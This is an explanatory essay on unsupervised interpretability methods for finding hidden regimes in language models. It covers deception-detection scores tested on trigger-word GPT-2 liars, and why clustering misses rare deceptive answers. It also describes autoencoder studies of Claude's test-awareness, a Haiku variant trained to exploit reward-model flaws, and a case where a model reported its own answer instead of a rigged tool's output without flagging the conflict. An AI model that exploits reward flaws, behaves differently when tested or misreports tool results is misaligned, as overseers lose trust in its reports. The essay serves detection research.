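The singular values, σ, measure how strongly the table extends along each of its main directions, from largest to smallest. A high score means that eight directions leave out much of the table. In three small models instructed to lie, the lie scored higher in all 92 pairs. Nyoma suggests that a lying model represents both the truth and the lie, which makes its activations more complex.

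The score also depends on the length of the prompt. If all n singular values were equal, the score would be 1 − 8/n, which is 0.20 for a ten-token prompt and 0.33 for a twelve-token prompt. Nyoma first developed the test on GPT-2 models that lied when they saw a trigger word. The comparison models, which were wrong but not lying, had no trigger in their prompts. The trigger's extra tokens could account for some of the difference in scores.

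A later check lengthened the honest prompts by repeating "Note:", and the score still identified the lie in 20 of 20 pairs. But repeating one word adds little variety, so the padded prompts are a weak match for instructions of the same length. The best evidence comes from a bluffing game in which models invented their own lies and the honest and deceptive prompts were nearly equal in length. The score was correct in all 35 pairs, but one prompt in each pair asked for deception and the other asked for help, so the score may reflect the request rather than the lie. The method also requires a pair that contains exactly one lie, which an auditor of ordinary conversations would not have.

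### Why a rare regime is hard to cluster

Suppose that a share p of a model's answers are deceptive, and that their average activation lies a distance D from that of the honest answers. Giving the deceptive answers their own cluster reduces the average squared distance by p(1 − p)D². Suppose also that the honest answers form a single bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of σ along its widest axis. Cutting that cloud in half reduces the average squared distance by 2σ²/π, as the split bell curve did. K-means with K = 2 will therefore prefer to isolate the deceptive answers only if

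$$p(1-p)D^2>\frac{2}{\pi}\sigma^2$$

If half the answers are deceptive, D must exceed 1.6σ. If one in 1,000 is, D must exceed 25σ.

A 6σ gap would be very large for a difference in how a model computes. A labelled probe with its threshold at 4σ would catch 98% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flag about one honest answer in 30,000. K-means would instead split the honest answers in half, because that would reduce the within-cluster variance by 0.64σ², while isolating the deceptive answers would reduce it by only 0.036σ².

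If the cloud of honest answers is equally wide in many directions, k-means can keep splitting it along new directions as K increases, and isolating the deceptive answers becomes the better choice only at about 18 clusters. Even then, the standard algorithm may miss them. If it starts from 18 randomly chosen answers, the chance that they include a deceptive one is less than 2%.

A Gaussian mixture does better as data accumulate, because it is fitted by probability rather than distance. In ten dimensions, an extra component has 66 parameters. With 10,000 answers, it must raise the log-likelihood by 304 to improve the BIC, but ten deceptive answers at 6σ would raise it by only about 111. With 100,000 answers, the threshold is 380, and a hundred deceptive answers would raise the log-likelihood by about 1,110. But extra components would also improve the BIC by fitting the distribution of honest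 answers more closely, so the deceptive component might be one of dozens.

HDBSCAN can find small groups where points are dense, and Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters as small as five points. But if ten lies are about ten different subjects, each may be closer to honest answers on its own subject than to the other lies.

An analyst could also collect answers from situations where a model is more likely to deceive. If that raised the share of deceptive answers to one in ten, the required gap would fall from 25σ to 2.7σ. These situations would have to resemble the ordinary ones in every other way, or the clusters might separate the two kinds of situation instead of separating deceptive answers from honest ones.

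### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are a different route to finding what a model represents without labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation h into a short description in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

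$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\text{rebuild}(\text{describe}(h))\rVert^2$$

The rebuilt activations account for 60–80% of the variance. Squared error gives more weight to prominent features here too, but rare thoughts are less of a problem than for k-means. K-means must use one of its K centres to represent a rare group, whereas the describing model writes a new description for each activation.

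The researchers used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. Pushing the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the rate in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something real in the model, but it is not good evidence that suspicion is a separate mode rather than a matter of degree.

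In another test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that its developers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. Agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause of the model's behavior without seeing any training data. But the autoencoder's describing model had started as a copy of the investigated model, so it had learned about the flaws too and may have drawn partly on that knowledge rather than on the activation. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help the agents, perhaps because the concept of these flaws was rare in that text.

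The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a specific source that wasn't in the passage. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Some bias may come from the start of training, when both models learned from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to imagine what a model would be thinking as it read a text.

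Each description takes about 500 tokens, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing only a sample of tokens can miss rare thoughts. If a thought is present at 20 of 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 will miss it 78% of the time. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the sampled descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's own writing did.

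Even an accurate description can leave it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. In one test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 had to report the tool's output, but it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Other evidence from inside the model suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer.

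## Grouping by mechanism instead of by activation

A model may have similar activations when it recalls the answer "Sweden" and when it guesses it, because the texts are alike. It may also have very different activations for two facts that it retrieved in the same way. Two studies from 2026 try to avoid this problem by clustering measurements of how a model produces its text. One measures which features of the prompt contribute to an answer, and the other measures which parts of the model a prediction depends on.

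### Tracing an answer back to the prompt

In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 300 ambiguous questions and collected 500 different answers to each, up to 20 tokens long. They used a separate model to turn each answer's meaning into a list of numbers, and computed an attribution vector to estimate how much each feature of the question contributed to the answer.

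The features come from transcoders. A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate one feed-forward block using a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. For a feature with activation $h_j$ and an answer token y, the attribution is

$$A_{j\to y}=h_j\,\frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial h_j}$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the model's score for y as the next token, minus its average score over the vocabulary. If a feature has an activation of 2, and $\ell_y$ rises by 0.3 for each extra unit of activation, the attribution is 0.6. The researchers averaged the attribution over the tokens of the answer.

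An attribution is a linear estimate of how much the score would fall if the feature were removed. It can be badly wrong when the effect is nonlinear. If the score were the square of the activation, a feature with an activation of 2 would have an attribution of 8, but removing it would lower the score by only 4. The method also leaves out effects that pass through later features.

The features may also not represent what they seem to. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines a feature that was active while a model planned its answers. The feature responded to technical vocabulary and to adverbs such as "effectively", even in plain descriptions of objects, and it did not activate on a reworded version of one planning passage. Transcoder features could be misleading in the same way.

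A more basic limit is that two answers can have different attributions just because they are worded differently, even if the model chose their content in the same way. The model processes the question before it writes anything, so every $h_j$ is the same for all 500 answers. The attribution vectors differ only in their gradients, which depend on the words of the answer.

### How the method sets the number of clusters

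The clustering borrows from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much accuracy a compressed description must give up. It minimises

$$\mathcal L=H+\beta\left[\gamma D_{\text{meaning}}+(1-\gamma)D_{\text{attribution}}\right]$$

H is the entropy of the clusters' shares, which is zero for one cluster and tends to grow with the number of clusters. Each D is the average distance from an answer to the centre of its cluster, using squared distance for meaning and absolute distance for attribution. The weight γ sets the balance between meaning and attribution, and β sets how much accuracy matters relative to simplicity.

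The algorithm starts with a single cluster. It splits a cluster when the gain in accuracy outweighs the added entropy, and dissolves one when the drop in entropy outweighs the lost accuracy. Cho and colleagues say that the optimisation therefore determines the number of clusters, K, but the analyst still has to choose β. For one question, raising β from 0.5 to 0.75 to 1 increased K from three to five to nine.

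The splitting rule does not require a gap. Cutting a single bell curve in half reduces the average squared distance by 2σ²/π and adds ln 2 to the entropy, so the rule accepts the cut whenever

$$\beta\sigma^2>\frac{\pi\ln 2}{2}\approx1.09$$

Cho and colleagues also compared their clusters with k-means clusters of similar entropy, formed from meaning alone or attribution alone. Their clusters had the lowest combined distortion in 94% of settings, but the comparison favours their method because it minimises almost exactly this quantity. The scoring also looks uneven. At one setting, their method left nearly all answers in a single cluster and had an attribution distortion of 18.9, while k-means on attributions formed at least two clusters and had a distortion of 45.1. Splitting a group cannot increase its distortion if each cluster uses its best centre. The k-means clusters were probably scored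 around means, although the best centre for absolute distances is a median.

### The same claim in bold and in plain type

One of the questions was "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'" With three clusters, two contained almost the same sentence naming a solo singer, except that the song's title was in bold in one and in plain type in the other. The third cluster contained answers that named a band and included a line of description. The singers' names varied widely within each cluster, and most pairs of clusters shared fewer than half of their 100 most distinctive features.

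The bold and plain answers agree in meaning but differ in attribution, as intended. But the difference seems to concern formatting rather than how the model arrived at a name. The quoted answers include Gloria Gaynor and Dusty Springfield, which are both wrong guesses (the singer was Joan Osborne). Another split separated answers that mention the model's knowledge cutoff from answers framed "as of now", which are two ways of dating a claim.

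### Steering the clusters

To test whether the features with large attributions affect the model's scores, Cho and colleagues took the most central answer in each cluster and selected the five or ten features with the largest attributions. They steered the model by scaling those features in the question, from removing them to doubling them, and measured the change in its scores for the cluster's answers. If the features support the cluster, stronger steering should raise the scores. The table gives the rank correlation between steering strength and the change in scores, as a range over settings of β and γ.

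| Model and questions | Central answer of a joint cluster | Random answer from the same cluster | Central answer of a meaning-only cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ambiguous questions | 0.22 to 0.49 | 0.12 to 0.34 | −0.20 to 0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B, ambiguous questions | 0.68 to 0.84 | 0.65 to 0.83 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple-choice exam | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.30 to 0.53 | −0.05 to 0.03 |
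| Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice exam | −0.04 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

The near-zero results in the last column indicate that answers with similar meanings can depend on different features of the question, so clustering by meaning is a poor guide to attribution.

The positive correlations provide less evidence about whether the clusters are separate. An attribution estimates the effect of scaling a feature, and the method groups answers with similar attributions. If the estimates are accurate, steering should therefore work on the whole group, and it would work equally well if the group were a slice of a continuum. In Qwen3-4B, the central answer did no better than a random one because answers in the same cluster shared about 93% of their top five features.

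The bottom row shows how unreliable the estimates can be. When the researchers removed the features that were supposed to support a cluster in Qwen3-8B, the cluster's score rose by 4 to 5 points on average, so an analyst who relied on those attributions would have had the direction of the effect wrong. The researchers call this result less decisive than their clustering result.

Cho and colleagues also tried the method on written reasoning from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Features from the first step had a correlation of 0.64 with the second step and 0.27 with the twelfth. The correlation was close to zero for most pairs of later steps.

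### Susceptibility

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, measured dependence on parts of the model instead of features of the prompt. They slightly altered the weights of Pythia-14M, a model with only 14 million parameters, and recorded which predictions got worse. For a component C, such as an attention head, the susceptibility of token y after context x is

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\text{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\right]$$

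Loss is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the actual next token. $\phi_C$ is how much altering C raises the average loss, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token, and L is the average loss over all tokens.

Suppose four alterations to a head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. If the same alterations raise the loss on a closing bracket by 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.0 and leave the loss on a comma unchanged, the bracket's susceptibility is −0.03 and the comma's is +0.01. A negative value means the prediction depends on the head more than the average prediction does. The susceptibility also estimates how the head would respond if that token in that context became slightly more common in the training data.

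Pythia-14M has 32 such components, so each token gets a profile of 32 numbers. Gordon and colleagues computed profiles for 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, including code, legal documents and emails. They linked each token to the 45 with the most similar profiles, with stronger links for closer pairs, and looked for groups with few links to the outside. The measure for this is conductance:

$$\text{conductance}(S)=\frac{\text{weight of links leaving } S}{\text{total weight of links from members of } S}$$

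If a group's links have a total weight of 1,000, and 100 of that weight is on links that lead outside the group, its conductance is 0.1. A random set of tokens has a conductance close to 1.

The search starts at a random token and follows links at random, occasionally jumping back to the start. It ranks tokens by how often this walk reaches them, then cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest. If the cut keeps more than 99% of the tokens reached, the algorithm treats them as part of one large mass and sets them aside. It also rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens. Repeating this until almost no tokens remained produced 510 groups.

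The number of clusters, K, is not set in advance, and using conductance favors groups separated by gaps. But the published procedure accepts or rejects a group by its size, however high its conductance. The average cluster has 976 tokens, so about 36% of the tokens belong to no cluster. Gordon and colleagues do not report running the search on surrogate profiles drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution.

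Their main method favours alterations to the weights that keep the loss low. When they tested a cruder method, plain Gaussian noise, the number of clusters fell to 288, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer had separate clusters. The choice of alterations therefore affects what the clusters distinguish.

### Patterns in the data

Gordon and colleagues link the clusters to the training data by using singular value decomposition to break next-token probabilities into "modes". They give a small example with three contexts that end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a new line always follows the second, and either can follow the third. If all three contexts are equally common and the third is evenly split, there are two modes, the average of the two continuations and the contrast between them. The third context has no weight on the contrast.

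A token's profile is then a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes:

$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi$$

The subscripts α and β label a pattern in contexts and a pattern in continuations (this β is unrelated to the earlier one). The weights s depend only on the data, and the responses $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ depend on the model. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, and therefore similar profiles. If the model does not respond to a mode, tokens that differ only in that mode are still grouped together.

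The equation explains why similar tokens should be near one another, but it does not predict gaps between clusters. If tokens mix several modes in gradually varying amounts, their profiles will vary gradually too. Clusters should form where one mode dominates, but researchers cannot check this directly because the true probabilities of natural text are unknown.

### What the 510 clusters contain

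The clustering sometimes separates different uses of the same token. Asterisks used for multiplication fall in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, and opening brackets after function names are separate from those before multiple-choice options. Other clusters combine different tokens with the same use, such as "thus", "therefore" and "hence", or the variable names that follow a multiplication sign. Still others contain "States" after "United", eight-space indents in code, or commas in the address lists of Enron's emails.

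A language model wrote the labels, and people reviewed them. In seven of the twelve clusters checked more closely, more than 90% of the sampled tokens fit a single theme. About half of the 510 clusters matched a sparse autoencoder feature in a related model, Pythia-70M.

The clusters remained cohesive in larger Pythia models. Gordon and colleagues kept the same groups of tokens and recalculated conductance using profiles from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and it stayed well below 1. The clusters are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still reflect word identity, because all the models learned from the same data and many clusters consist of a single token in a particular context.

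Clustering plain activations may reveal much the same things. The k-means clusters from Qwen described earlier also separated uses of the word "in" by context. Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with autoencoder features but not with clusters of Pythia-14M's own activations, so it is unclear how much the extra measurement adds.

### Asking a question and subtracting

LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, stay with activations but remove much of what the text itself contributes. They put the same question Q in front of every input p, such as whether an object can be found in the desert, and subtract the activation without the question:

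$$\Delta^Q(p)=m(Q\,\|\,p)-m(p)$$

Here m is the activation at the last token of the final block. The researchers found a steering direction by contrasting inputs that the model answered "yes" with inputs that it answered "no". Adding that direction in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B changed "no" to "yes" for 11 or 12 of 12 unrelated objects, such as a piano. A direction for malicious instructions changed none of 12.

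The method needs no human labels, but it cannot reveal a regime that nobody thought to ask about, because the analyst's question defines the feature. If an analyst asked whether the model is recalling or guessing, the result would reflect the model's self-assessment, which might not match what it did.

### When a visible pattern plays no part

A pattern inside a model can look like a mechanism without affecting the answer. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, using GPT-2 models trained with two methods, Coconut and CODI. These models, like Ramjee's, reason in continuous thoughts.

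Earlier researchers gave Coconut a task of following links through a graph. With each thought, the model's probabilities shifted towards points on the correct route, which looked like a search that explores the graph one level at a time. Aswal and colleagues trained a control on the same sequence of lessons but replaced the fed-back activations with fixed, learned tokens. The control showed the same pattern. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but had its lessons disrupted showed the reverse. The pattern therefore did not come from the feedback.

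They then removed the thoughts altogether and measured accuracy.

| Model | Graph task | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disrupted lessons | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Accuracy might stay the same without the thoughts even if a model normally uses them, because another part of the network could compensate. Aswal and colleagues therefore kept the thoughts in place and used causal tracing, the method applied earlier to recall and guessing. They ran each model on a different prompt and replaced its thoughts with those from the original prompt. On the graph task, this recovered essentially none of the original answer, so the thoughts that showed the search pattern made no measurable contribution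 to it.

On arithmetic, most of the models clearly relied on the thoughts. Earlier researchers had taken it as evidence when they could read intermediate results from the thoughts, but even on arithmetic, this pattern also appeared in controls. A researcher therefore has to test the particular pattern, because showing that the activations matter is not enough.

Strong steering can mislead in the opposite way. On the graph task, greatly amplifying Coconut's thoughts along the directions that most affect its loss changed some answers, and did so more often than amplifying random directions. As with the directions for unfamiliar names, steering produced an effect that hardly appeared in normal use. These models were small, had six thoughts each, and were trained separately for each task, so the results may differ in larger systems.

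### Regimes or a finer inventory

Neither set of mechanism-based clusters amounts to regimes like recall or guessing. A regime must recur across questions with different wording, but Cho and colleagues' clusters cannot, because their attribution vectors record a feature's exact position in one question. Summing each feature's attribution over positions would make different questions comparable, but would lose some detail about where the information came from.

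The susceptibility clusters recur across texts, but they are much narrower than regimes. Gordon and colleagues say that even their most abstract examples are "still quite low-level". They sort the clusters into grammar, mathematics, code, formatting and fixed phrases, but these categories describe the text and did not come from the susceptibility profiles. The 510 clusters are closer to an inventory of the patterns a small model has learned than to a set of regimes.

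Regimes could still exist at a coarser level. A researcher could cluster the average profiles of the 510 groups and check whether fixed phrases, which a model has to memorise, separate from patterns that follow a general rule. Pythia-14M probably stores too few facts for a useful comparison of recall and guessing. Larger models would suit this better, but they yielded only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because their susceptibilities are harder to estimate.

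Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. Collecting activations takes one ordinary run of the model, whereas Cho and colleagues' main experiment needed separate gradients for each of up to three million tokens in 150,000 answers. Gordon and colleagues used 16 high-end graphics processors for Pythia-14M and 40 for the largest model, with runs of up to five days. Much of that computation probably went to repeatedly measuring the loss on 780,000 tokens under altered weights. A study of a few hundred recalled and guessed answers with matched wording would need far fewer measurements and would address the question more directly.
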